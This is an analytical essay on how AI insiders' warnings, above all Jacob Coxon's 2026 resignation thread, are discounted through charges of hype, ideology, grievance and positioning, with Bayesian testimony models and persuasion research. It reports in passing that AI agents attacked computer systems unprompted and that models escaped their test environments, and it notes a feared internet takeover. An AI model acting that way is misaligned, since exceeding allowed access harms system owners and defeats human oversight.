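# How the motives of AI insiders are used to discount their warnings

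## AI employees' warnings and the charges made against them

Since 2023, some people who build advanced AI systems have publicly warned that those systems, or their employers' next ones, could do catastrophic harm. Critics have often responded with claims about the speakers' motives. The most widely read of these warnings came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned on 8 September 2026 from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and explained why in seven posts on the social platform X. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last few months at Anthropic. The technology blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counted 169 million views of the first post within five days.

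Among other claims, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything; it is self-improving if it designs its own successors.) Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he faulted the two companies for different things. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to be as careful as they were.

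Coxon also wrote that people building AI, including his colleagues, "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) reproduces the post. If anything, he thought, executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he also proposed that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

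Coxon's claims were limited. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure it is under, but never called it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. According to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. The danger he described was also in the future and conditional. He told WIRED that systems could become extraordinarily dangerous if developers fail to solve basic safety problems, as Gonzales (2026) relays in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. His warning therefore differed from whistleblowing as most people picture it, with a leaked document and a broken rule. Coxon was mostly asking the public to take seriously something his industry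 had already partly acknowledged.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend), replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He later clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Hubinger confirmed what Coxon had said about belief inside the company, but he did not say that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. He also stayed in his job, and his forecast covered ten years, while Coxon's ran to the end of the decade.

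Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. His second was that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked computer systems without being asked to, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.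 He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, which Anthropic immediately committed to do, and then seeking common limits, first among companies in democracies and later between governments.

According to paddo, Amodei told CNN the following day that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. The blogger thinks the two men agree about the danger but disagree about how to respond, and the texts support this reading. Coxon suggested a ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejected the idea that AI development carries fixed odds of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. Someone with that view can accept nearly everything Coxon said about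 the danger and still think it right to keep building AI.

Coxon's thread was one of many insider warnings, which are public or official statements by current or former employees of an AI developer that its work or systems are dangerous. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the best known. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned in May 2024, as did his colleague Jan Leike, who wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

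OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his memo about the company's weak security was part of the reason. Some employees who give warnings have kept their jobs. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies (Nolan's figure is 1,300) signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

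The earlier resignations all reached far smaller audiences than Coxon's. Leike's post drew about 6 million views and Sharma's about 1 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to timing, especially the public's turn against data centres, and observes that a cascade of attention can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. The view count is therefore no reason to believe Coxon over Sharma or Hinton.

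### The four charges

Critics make a motive charge when they respond to a warning by alleging why the speaker made it instead of addressing whether it is true. Amodei complains of three such charges in his September essay, writing that Anthropic is accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture" when it talks about risk. People who leave a company on bad terms face a fourth charge, that they are acting out of resentment.

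- Ideology: the speaker has absorbed the creed of a movement, usually effective altruism, which tries to do the most good by evidence and reasoning and funds much work on AI risk; the investor Marc Andreessen was making this charge when, as Fortune (2024) reported, he called AI safety critics, or "doomers", "a cult".
- Grievance: the speaker has fallen out with an employer and is settling a score, a suspicion that Stanciuc tried to rule out in Hubinger's case by noting that his statement was no "disgruntled exit".
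- Competitive positioning: the speaker wants rules that the speaker's own company can live with and its rivals cannot, which is how Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) explains Amodei's "doomsday fears".
- Hype: the speaker describes the product as dangerous because a dangerous product sounds powerful, and a powerful one attracts customers and investors.

The charge made against insiders depends a good deal on whether they have a financial stake in the company. Those with a salary and shares can be accused of hype, while those who gave up both can be questioned about the quarrel that led them to do so.

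### Lying, biased or used

The labels do not specify what the accuser is alleging. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reports that one of the first reactions to Coxon's thread was to call it a marketing ploy. This could mean that Coxon does not believe what he wrote, that he believes it because he has spent his working life in companies that benefit from such beliefs, or that he believes it, perhaps for good reasons, but someone else arranged for it to be publicized at a useful moment. Evidence that refutes one of these accusations may not refute the other two.

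An accusation of lying should be judged by evidence of the speaker's real opinion: private messages, conduct that fits or contradicts the words, and anything said before there was something to gain. Coxon offered such evidence when he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation because he had left before any of his shares vested. Amodei also offers some in his November essay, where he writes that he was working on the risks of AI in 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded". A wish to promote Anthropic cannot have produced a belief older than the company, though it could affect how loudly he voices that belief now.

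Support from his colleagues Hubinger and Marks makes it much harder to say that Coxon invented the mood at his workplace. But they still work there, so anyone who suspects the whole company of marketing will suspect them too. Coxon also says that executives play down the danger in public, and Amodei said in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. If they are right, the industry has indeed been insincere, but by playing down the danger rather than exaggerating it.

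A sincere speaker can still err in a predictable direction. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) calls the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and attributes it to Coxon's surroundings, saying Coxon has been "huffing the fumes from the AI psychosis factory". This explanation doesn't accuse anyone of lying. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also treats the labs' beliefs as sincere and attributes their conduct to a "technological salvation ideology". He offers this as a guess, and it mainly concerns why the companies build hazardous systems rather than why their staff warn about them.

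Diaries and private messages are useless against this accusation, because they could show only that the speaker is sincere, which the accuser already grants. The useful evidence is about how the belief arose and whether people outside the suspected influence share it. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Anthropic's internal culture cannot explain those answers. But they are milder than Hubinger's view, since the survey asked about future AI in general and he was speaking of the next ten years. A whole field can also have its own biases.

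Bias can also push people in a lab to carry on. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pressing ahead.

Some critics point to a speaker's self-interest without disputing the warning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and he agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse. He objects that Amodei's company is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes Amodei the wrong person to decide how fast the industry should go. This objection is a reason to examine the proposed remedy closely, but not to think the danger is smaller.

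The charge that a speaker is being used can be true even if the speaker is honest and clear-headed. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, describes the publicity around the resignation as an apparent "coordinated effort" by what Torres calls TESCREAL folks. The acronym stands for a family of futurist movements that includes effective altruism. Testing this claim would mean looking at contacts, payments and timing, including who knew beforehand, who helped with the wording, and who had funded whom. The speaker's sincerity is irrelevant to this test, and the speaker may not know whether the publicity was coordinated.

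Proof of coordination would explain why so many people heard Coxon. It would weaken his warning only if the organisers had shaped its content or chosen him because he was more alarmed than his colleagues. The second possibility gets too little attention. A campaign that searches several thousand employees for the most frightened one and gives that person a global audience misleads the public even if nobody lies. The July letter, signed by at least 1,100 people, is some evidence against this possibility, but its signers asked for the means to slow down and did not endorse Coxon's forecast.

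Charges of hype and competitive positioning usually imply that the insider is lying, although a founder may well come to believe what suits the company. A charge of ideology nearly always implies sincere bias. A charge of grievance can imply either, since an angry person may exaggerate on purpose or honestly remember things as worse than they were.

### Sincerity and competence

Anyone who takes another person's word relies on the speaker being sincere (believing what they say) and competent (having the position and ability to know whether it is true). The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker analysed trust in a speaker along these lines in *Against Gullibility* (1994). A speaker can have one quality without the other, as when a liar knows the facts or an honest witness was looking the wrong way.

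Charges about motive mainly attack an insider's sincerity. Critics who accuse an insider of lying deny that sincerity outright. Those who allege bias accept that the insider is sincere but cast some doubt on their competence by questioning their judgement. An allegation of bias gives no reason to doubt the insider's access to information, since an engineer with a strong ideology still knows what colleagues said at lunch.

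Critics also questioned Coxon's competence. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to the thread that he was surprised at "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". His objection concerns Coxon's experience rather than his motives, and it depends on facts about Coxon's work, some of which are disputed. Axios reports that Coxon spent four months at Anthropic, and Bremmer's figure leaves out Coxon's years at OpenAI. However, as paddo notes, Coxon worked on pretraining and not on alignment. Newport argues that agents built on language models cannot become superintelligent on their own, and the merit of that argument doesn't depend on Coxon's work history.

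Some parts of the warning require more trust than others. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that models from both companies broke out of their test environments over the summer and got into real computer systems. The companies announced this themselves, so nobody has to take Coxon's word for it. His account of what his colleagues believe does depend on his sincerity, but it requires little special competence, since he worked among them. The forecast requires far more trust. Hubinger's 10% is, in paddo's words, "a belief, not a measurement", and everyone who makes the forecast could be sincere and still have no reliable way of knowing whether it is right.

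## How a suspected motive lowers belief in a report

Outsiders can use probability theory to decide how much to believe an insider's report of something they cannot see themselves. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, devised a model for scientists whose measuring instrument may be broken, and philosophers have since applied it to human witnesses. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, treat it as one of the two most prominent models of its kind.

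### The arithmetic of distrust

Suppose an employee announces that her company's unreleased AI system has broken out of its test environment. The hearer needs three numbers:

- h is the probability that the hearer gave to an escape before she spoke, also called the prior.
- r is the probability that she is reliable. In this model a reliable source announces an escape if there was one and never otherwise.
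- a is the probability that an unreliable source would announce an escape anyway, whether or not there was one.

The hearer's belief after the announcement should then be:

h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

The top line covers the ways she could make the announcement and be right, and the bottom line covers all the ways she could make it.

This is easier to see with 1,000 companies, each with one such employee, and with h at 0.1, r at 0.8 and a at 0.5. A system has escaped at 100 of the companies. There, 80 employees are reliable and announce it, and 10 of the 20 unreliable ones also announce it. At the other 900 companies, nothing has escaped. The 720 reliable employees keep quiet, but 90 of the 180 unreliable ones announce an escape anyway. The public hears 180 announcements, of which 90 are true, so it should give any one of them a 50% chance of being true.

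Suppose critics persuade the public that most of these employees are promoting their companies, and r drops to 0.2. The same count gives 60 true announcements and 360 false ones, so 14% are true. If r drops to zero, there are 50 true announcements and 450 false ones, and belief returns to its original 10%.

In this model, suspecting a speaker's motive can lower a hearer's belief only to where it stood before the report. The worst the hearer can learn about the speaker is that her words have no connection with the facts, and such words are not evidence in either direction. A critic who proved that Coxon's thread was pure marketing would remove one reason for alarm, but he would not give anyone a reason to think AI safer than they thought it before they read the thread.

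Bovens and Hartmann's model leaves out one exception. Merdes and colleagues compare that model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which a source can also be a systematic liar. A hearer who has identified such a liar should believe the opposite of what the liar says, so a warning from one would be evidence of safety. To fit this description, an AI insider would have to know whether the danger was real and warn mainly when it was not. The usual charges of ideology, grievance, positioning and hype are instead that the speaker would warn whether or not the danger was real. The closest case to a true reversal would be a company that talked up danger only to cover for disappointing products, and a critic who means that needs evidence about the products.

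Someone who charges that the speaker would warn regardless is making a claim about *a*, which matters nearly as much as *r*. The table gives the belief a hearer who started at 10% should end up with.

| Chance that the source is reliable (r) | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82% | 50% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 25% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 14% | 12% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A rather untrustworthy speaker (r = 0.2) who had little reason to invent the story deserves slightly more belief than a middling one (r = 0.5) with an even chance of inventing it. So it helps to ask what exactly a motive would have led someone to say. Resentment explains why a former employee criticizes a company, but it explains much less well why he says that a particular system escaped in a particular way, when he could have complained about his manager. Almost any of the suspected motives, however,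 could lead someone to say "AI is dangerous".

A report should also change how much the hearer trusts the speaker. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a woman who believes that vaccines do not cause autism and sees an acquaintance claim online that they do. She should become slightly less sure of her belief and also trust the acquaintance less. In the model, trust after the report is hr / (hr + (1 − r)a). With the numbers used above, if a hearer thought an employee 80% likely to be reliable, that trust falls to 44% when she reports something the hearer thought improbable. If the hearer already thought an escape 70% likely, trust in her would rise to 85%. So two people can read the same thread and reach opposite views of its author's honesty only because they already disagreed about AI.

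It also lets a hearer count the same doubt twice. The formula for belief already accounts for the claim's improbability. A hearer might reach 50% and notice that his trust has fallen to 44%. If he then repeats the calculation with the lower figure, he will end up at 22% without having learned anything new. People may do something like this when they cite the wildness of a warning as proof that the speaker is a fanatic, and then cite the fanaticism as a reason to disbelieve the warning.

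Support from colleagues can restore some of the lost belief if the colleagues are independent. Bovens and Hartmann call two instruments independent if, once the facts are fixed, one's report does not influence the other's. Ten independent employees, each with an r of only 0.2, would raise a 10% belief to about 86%. If a shared creed would have made all ten speak up whatever the facts, their announcements count as one, and belief rises only to 14%. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks fall somewhere between these cases. They worked in the same building and may have read the same essays, but they could have contradicted one another, and Hubinger did differ from Coxon on whether Anthropic was acting responsibly.

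The model fits a report of an escape, which either happened or did not, better than it fits a forecast like Hubinger's. A forecast can have a low r even when the forecaster is honest, because r depends on competence as well as sincerity.

### Evidence that does not pass through the speaker

So far the hearer has had only the employee's word. Suppose the employee also publishes logs of the escape, and outside engineers confirm that they are genuine. The engineers then ask how much more likely such logs are if the system escaped than if it did not. That comparison does not depend on her reliability, so the logs are equally strong evidence even if she owns shares or hates her manager.

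Doubt about a speaker limits how much a report can raise belief. Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, describe a hearer who starts at 50% and thinks a speaker 60% likely to be reliable. However strong the evidence the speaker reports, the hearer's belief cannot rise above 80%. For a hearer who starts at 10% and thinks the speaker 80% likely to be reliable, the limit is 50%. An insider cannot get past this limit by describing something more alarming in the same post. To do so, she has to provide something that people can examine without relying on her.

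Readers may still have to rely partly on an insider who publishes documents, because she chooses which ones to release. If she is biased, she may leave out the reassuring ones without forging anything. Engineers can more easily check that a log is real than that it is typical.

The public does not have to take Coxon's word for the escapes of summer 2026, but the evidence for them still comes partly from the companies that announced them. Someone convinced that the warnings are hype could suspect those announcements too. However, the AI systems got into other people's computers, and the owners could contradict the companies' account.

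Oaksford and Hahn use two examples to show how much the hearer's own knowledge matters. In one, a woman urges someone to invest in her company, and a third person objects that she is a sociopath. In the other, a doctor advises a patient to stop smoking, and someone objects that the doctor smokes. The investor has no prior view of the company, so if the objection halves his trust in the woman, his belief falls from 99.5% to 75%. The same loss of trust lowers the patient's belief only from 99.9% to 92%, because she already thought it 80% likely that she should stop before she heard the doctor's advice.

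By this reasoning, accusing someone of an ulterior motive should do the most harm to warnings about things the public knows least about. Unreleased systems inside AI companies are a strong example. Insiders' testimony is also most needed there, since nobody outside can supply it.

### How people discount in practice

Most people seem to use a rule of thumb instead of doing these calculations. The social psychologist Harold Kelley described it as the discounting principle: people give less weight to one possible cause of an event when another plausible cause is present. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) applied the principle to persuasion. A statement may come from the facts, from the speaker's own character and history, or from the pressure of the situation. If the speaker's history already explains the statement, hearers rely less on the facts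 to explain it. Under Kelley's augmentation principle, hearers infer that the facts were compelling when the speaker's history or situation should have given the speaker reason to say the opposite.

The discounting principle gets the direction of the adjustment right, because a is high when a motive would have produced the statement anyway. But it doesn't give the size of the adjustment. A motive can be plausible and still be too weak to have produced the statement. For example, many people own shares in their employer and never predict that its products will kill everyone.

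Wood describes a 1978 experiment in which she, Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken separated two ways a hearer can explain a statement away. The subjects read about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting the river. The company could clean up quickly and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The subjects, whose opinions were neutral at the start, then read a pro-environment campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor. The psychologists varied what the subjects knew about his past, which tied him to either environmental or industrial interests. They also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who lived off tourism.

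When the lawyer had an environmentalist past, subjects suspected a knowledge bias. They thought he was sincere but had a lopsided picture of the issue. When he addressed environmentalists, they suspected a reporting bias, an unwillingness to say what he really thought, and rated him insincere. In both cases he persuaded subjects less than when he spoke against his own background or his audience's wishes.

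In these terms, the charge of ideology alleges a knowledge bias, and the charge of hype usually alleges a reporting bias. Subjects who suspected a knowledge bias discounted the lawyer even though they thought he meant every word. An unexpected past did help him. Coxon's past was also somewhat unexpected, because one would expect worried people to work in alignment, not pretraining. His work in pretraining weakens his claim to expertise in safety, but it also makes it harder to attribute his fears to his line of work.

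Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published a well-known experiment on speakers of this sort in 1966. In it, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. Wood lists the experiment among nine studies, the earliest from 1942. In these studies, speakers who defied expectations generally struck people as more honest, expert and impartial than speakers who confirmed them, and changed more minds. Such speakers belong in the column of the table above where a is 0.1.

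The effect did not appear every time. Wood also cites a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano that included a speaker the subjects had no expectations about. Compared with him, speakers who said what everyone expected were slightly less credible but just as persuasive. If that result is typical, speakers gain more from saying something unexpected than they lose from being predictable, and an alignment researcher who warns about alignment may lose less than critics suppose.

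How people interpret an AI executive's warning depends on what they expect executives to say. Someone who assumes that companies always call their products safe will hear Amodei's warnings as an admission against his own interest. Someone who already believes that such warnings are hype expects an AI company to call its product dangerous, and hears the same words as advertising. This second hearer would not count any warning from an executive as speaking against interest unless the executive also stopped working on AI.

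Wood suspected that if a position is extreme and far from the hearer's own, the hearer will attribute it to bias even when the speaker's past makes it surprising. The formula for trust gives the same result for claims that the hearer finds very improbable, and many people find human extinction within a decade very improbable.

### Overestimating self-interest

To discount a report by the right amount, listeners need to know how strongly a motive affects people. They seem to overestimate the effect of money. In a study published in 1998, Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked students whether they would give blood for free and whether they would for $15. According to the newsletter Experimental History, 63% said they would donate for free and 73% for the money, a difference that was not statistically significant. When asked about their peers, the students guessed 32% and 62%. They thought $15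 would add 30 percentage points to other people's willingness, three times what it added to their own.

That study was small and used only undergraduates. In *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, Brick, Fillon and colleagues (2021) repeated it in a preregistered study of 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. In both countries, participants overestimated the effect of payment on blood donation by a little under 0.6 of a standard deviation. They also overestimated how much being a smoker affects a person's views on smoking policy, by 0.75 of a standard deviation in one sample and 0.84 in the other.

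One weakness of the blood donation result is that it compares guesses about others with what people say about themselves. Only about 3% of people actually give blood, according to Experimental History, so the students may have overstated their own willingness to donate more than they underestimated their peers'. The smoking result is harder to explain this way, because neither view on smoking policy is an obvious thing to boast about.

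Fifteen dollars is also a much smaller incentive than an equity stake in Anthropic, which may well sway people as strongly as cynics think. Still, the error these studies found runs in one direction, and it would lead hearers to overestimate a whenever a speaker has something to gain. If r is 0.8 and a is really 0.5, setting a at 0.9 lowers a hearer's belief from the correct 50% to 38%.

A speaker who denies having a selfish motive may arouse more suspicion. Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, describes Miller's later theory that people treat self-interest as the normal and proper reason for doing anything. Someone who gives a selfish reason sounds candid, since there seems to be no point in making it up, while someone who gives an unselfish reason may seem to be hiding a selfish one. Ylikoski also describes Ratner and Miller's argument that people feel entitled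 to take a public stand only on issues in which they have a stake. An insider who keeps her shares therefore has an obvious interest, while one who gives them up has to explain why the issue concerns her.

Newman and Cain found that people disapprove more of an act with both charitable and commercial motives than of a purely commercial one. *Tainted altruism*, a replication with 501 people meant to be fairly representative of the US population, confirmed the effect. A company that says it exists to make AI safe, and makes money by selling AI, is exposed to this reaction. However, these experiments measured approval, so they may explain why people resent Anthropic's warnings, but they don't establish that anyone believes the warnings less.

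### Arguments against the person

Logic textbooks call an attack on the speaker an argument ad hominem ("against the person") and have traditionally listed it as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn summarise experiments by Frans van Eemeren and colleagues, whose subjects rated ad hominem replies as less reasonable than a control reply, especially in scientific discussions. Among these ad hominem replies, plain abuse scored worst, pointing to the speaker's circumstances scored somewhat better, and "you do it too" scored best.

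The same arguments still change people's minds. Oaksford and Hahn gave 32 psychology students 16 short dialogues in which one person had heard an argument for some claim, such as that Ford cars drive better, and another attacked whoever had made the argument, for example by saying "He doesn't know the first thing about cars." On average, the students put belief in the claim at 0.50 before the attack and 0.37 after it. A formula of Bovens and Hartmann's type fitted the answers very well. The attacks that van Eemeren's subjects had considered unreasonable lowered belief about as much as the control did, though plain abuse may have lowered it slightly less.

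The experiment cannot show whether the students' belief in the claim only fell back to its level before any argument, or fell further because they treated a discredited argument as evidence for the opposite. Oaksford and Hahn calculated that initial level from the students' later answers instead of asking for it. The attacker in the dialogues also insisted that the claim was false, so some of the drop may be a response to that and not to the insult.

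A larger study was closer to the situation of a technical expert. Fradera (2018), in *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques*, describes how Ralph Barnes and his team showed about 500 undergraduates a series of scientific claims, each from a named researcher. The claims were obscure or invented, to keep existing opinions from affecting the results. Students trusted a claim less when the researcher was alleged to have behaved badly in the past, whether or not the behaviour was related to the claim. Such an allegation could do as much damage as criticism of the evidence. This is a poor way to judge a claim when evidence is available, though people are probably most vulnerable to it when the claim is obscure.

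Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, take a kinder view of the public. In their experiment, the effect of an attack on a witness depended on how relevant it was to whether the witness was likely to be right. People did not follow the rule that an argument should have no effect if it breaks the procedure of fair discussion. Bhatia and Oaksford were interested in jurors whom a judge tells to ignore a witness's bad character, and they doubt that people can do this. If they are right, asking the public to forget that Amodei runs an AI company would be futile, and it might be better to tell people how much his position ought to matter.

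### When the motive is a fair argument

Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, held that an ad hominem argument can properly be used to criticise what a speaker argues by attacking her credibility. He treated the charge of bias as a separate type of ad hominem. He reasoned that a biased person is less likely to have considered the evidence on both sides, so her conclusion deserves less credit. Bondy (2015), in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments*, also thinks these arguments are often legitimate, but sees no need for a special theory to explain why. For Bondy, facts about a speaker can be evidence about how far to trust her argument, and a hearer may use them like any other evidence.

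The argument is legitimate, then, if the hearer is relying on the speaker's word or judgement, if there is some evidence of the bias, and if the hearer concludes only that her statement deserves less weight. The quality of the evidence matters as much as the form of the argument. Oaksford and Hahn quote two objections to a politician who lectures voters about family life. One is that someone once saw him arguing with his wife, and the other is that he cheats on her. Both are attacks on the man, but only the second gives much reason to stop listening. Likewise, the fact that an engineer once attended a meeting of effective altruists gives little reason to discount her warning. There is much more reason if a movement's donors pay her salary and would stop paying if she changed her mind.

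The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin. A critic commits it by concluding "this is false" from "she believes this because of her friends", or by citing her friends to dismiss evidence that anyone could inspect. Andreessen's description of AI safety critics as a cult could be a fair reason to give less weight to their forecasts if he showed that the group punishes doubt, but it would not refute the logs of an escape. Hamiel's remark that Coxon has been breathing the fumes of his workplace might explain how an intelligent person came to believe something absurd, but someone first has to show that the belief is absurd.

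The same tests apply to people who say that AI is safe. Investors and executives profit from reassurance too, and a hearer who discounts Coxon for his supposed motives should discount them for theirs. If the hearer puts the danger at 10%, and an unreliable source would offer reassurance half the time, then reassurance from a source with r at 0.8 should lower his estimate to about 1%. With r at 0.2, it should fall only to about 7%. If he decides that everyone in the argument is talking for money and none of them can be believed, his estimate stays at 10%.

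## Dismissing warnings as effective-altruist or “doomer” ideology

Critics who blame AI warnings on ideology usually accept that the speakers mean what they say. Their complaint is about how the speakers came to believe it. At its strongest, the argument has four steps:

1. Many people who work on safety at AI companies already feared AI before they got there.
2. They read the same writers, draw on the same donors and befriend one another, so few people close to them will tell them they are wrong.
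3. They have come to see danger in almost any evidence. When a model misbehaves, they take it as proof of the problem, and when it behaves well, they suspect it of hiding something.
4. They would therefore sound the alarm whatever happened inside the companies, and outsiders learn nothing about AI from hearing them do it.

In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, a critic who reaches this conclusion is putting r near zero and a near one.

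There is plenty of evidence that many AI insiders worried about AI early and had close ties to communities that shared this worry. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes the web forum LessWrong as the place to take human-level AI seriously in the 2010s, before the mainstream did, and reports that many people who later became influential in AI read it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly. Most of their early hires came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism (EA).

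Effective altruism's main funder, Open Philanthropy, made AI safety a priority in 2016, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*. Compact's *misanthropic altruism* reports that six EA-aligned grantmakers spent $1.25 billion in 2025, though such funders also pay for global health and animal welfare. People also move between the funders and AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the foundation to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He had led a team that investigated the beliefs behind the foundation's priorities, and he recalls that an early summary of its hypotheses about AI was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad."

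The evidence that these people can no longer recognise good news is much weaker. The most thoughtful case for it comes from Rao (2026), a blogger who has known the community for nearly twenty years and has many friends in it. In *EA Safety*, he says he thinks they are good at expressing doubt as a number but bad at questioning the framework that produced it. Someone might drop from 80% to 60% confidence without asking whether another discipline or moral tradition covers something the framework leaves out.

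Rao offers this as a hypothesis, and several of his examples concern values, such as which futures matter. A strange view about future generations could distort a person's priorities, but it's hard to see how it would make an engineer misread a server log. Hubinger also doesn't fit the argument well, because he considers today's models low risk despite matching the profile about as closely as anyone could. He came to Anthropic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

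### From “Baptists” to a “hoax”

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, gave the charge its best-known early form in June 2023. In *AI will save the world* (Andreessen, 2023), he borrowed two names from Prohibition in the United States, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from the ban. His "Baptists" are the missionaries of a moral panic about AI, and his "bootleggers" are the people who take advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The technology newsletter Disconnect quotes him saying that some critics are "paid to be doomers", which makes the two groups hard to tell apart, because a researcher with a safety grant could be a sincere believer and also make a living from the belief.

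Andreessen also argued that the danger was not real. He wrote that people own and control AI as they do any other technology, and that it will not come alive and decide to murder anyone. That argument does not depend on the motives of the people giving the warnings. His claim about control looks weaker since the Hugging Face attack.

By November 2025 the charge had reached the White House. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion. His source for the figure was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She traces much of their funding to a few donors, including Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz,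 Skype's Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave by far the most.

Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure covers efforts to study and reduce the risk, so it is not a publicity budget. As evidence that the money changed minds, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely their newspapers can criticise an industry the government favours. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If donors had caused the public's fear, more of it would presumably be about extinction.

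After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation. They linked it to the coming election and the threat from open-source AI, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made the charge at greater length on the news site The Free Press on 14 September. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, calls EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He compares its followers to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else comply. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Attempted Coup'*, Sankar opens with Coxon and offers Bankman-Fried as a warning of how talk of saving humanity can hide self-interest.

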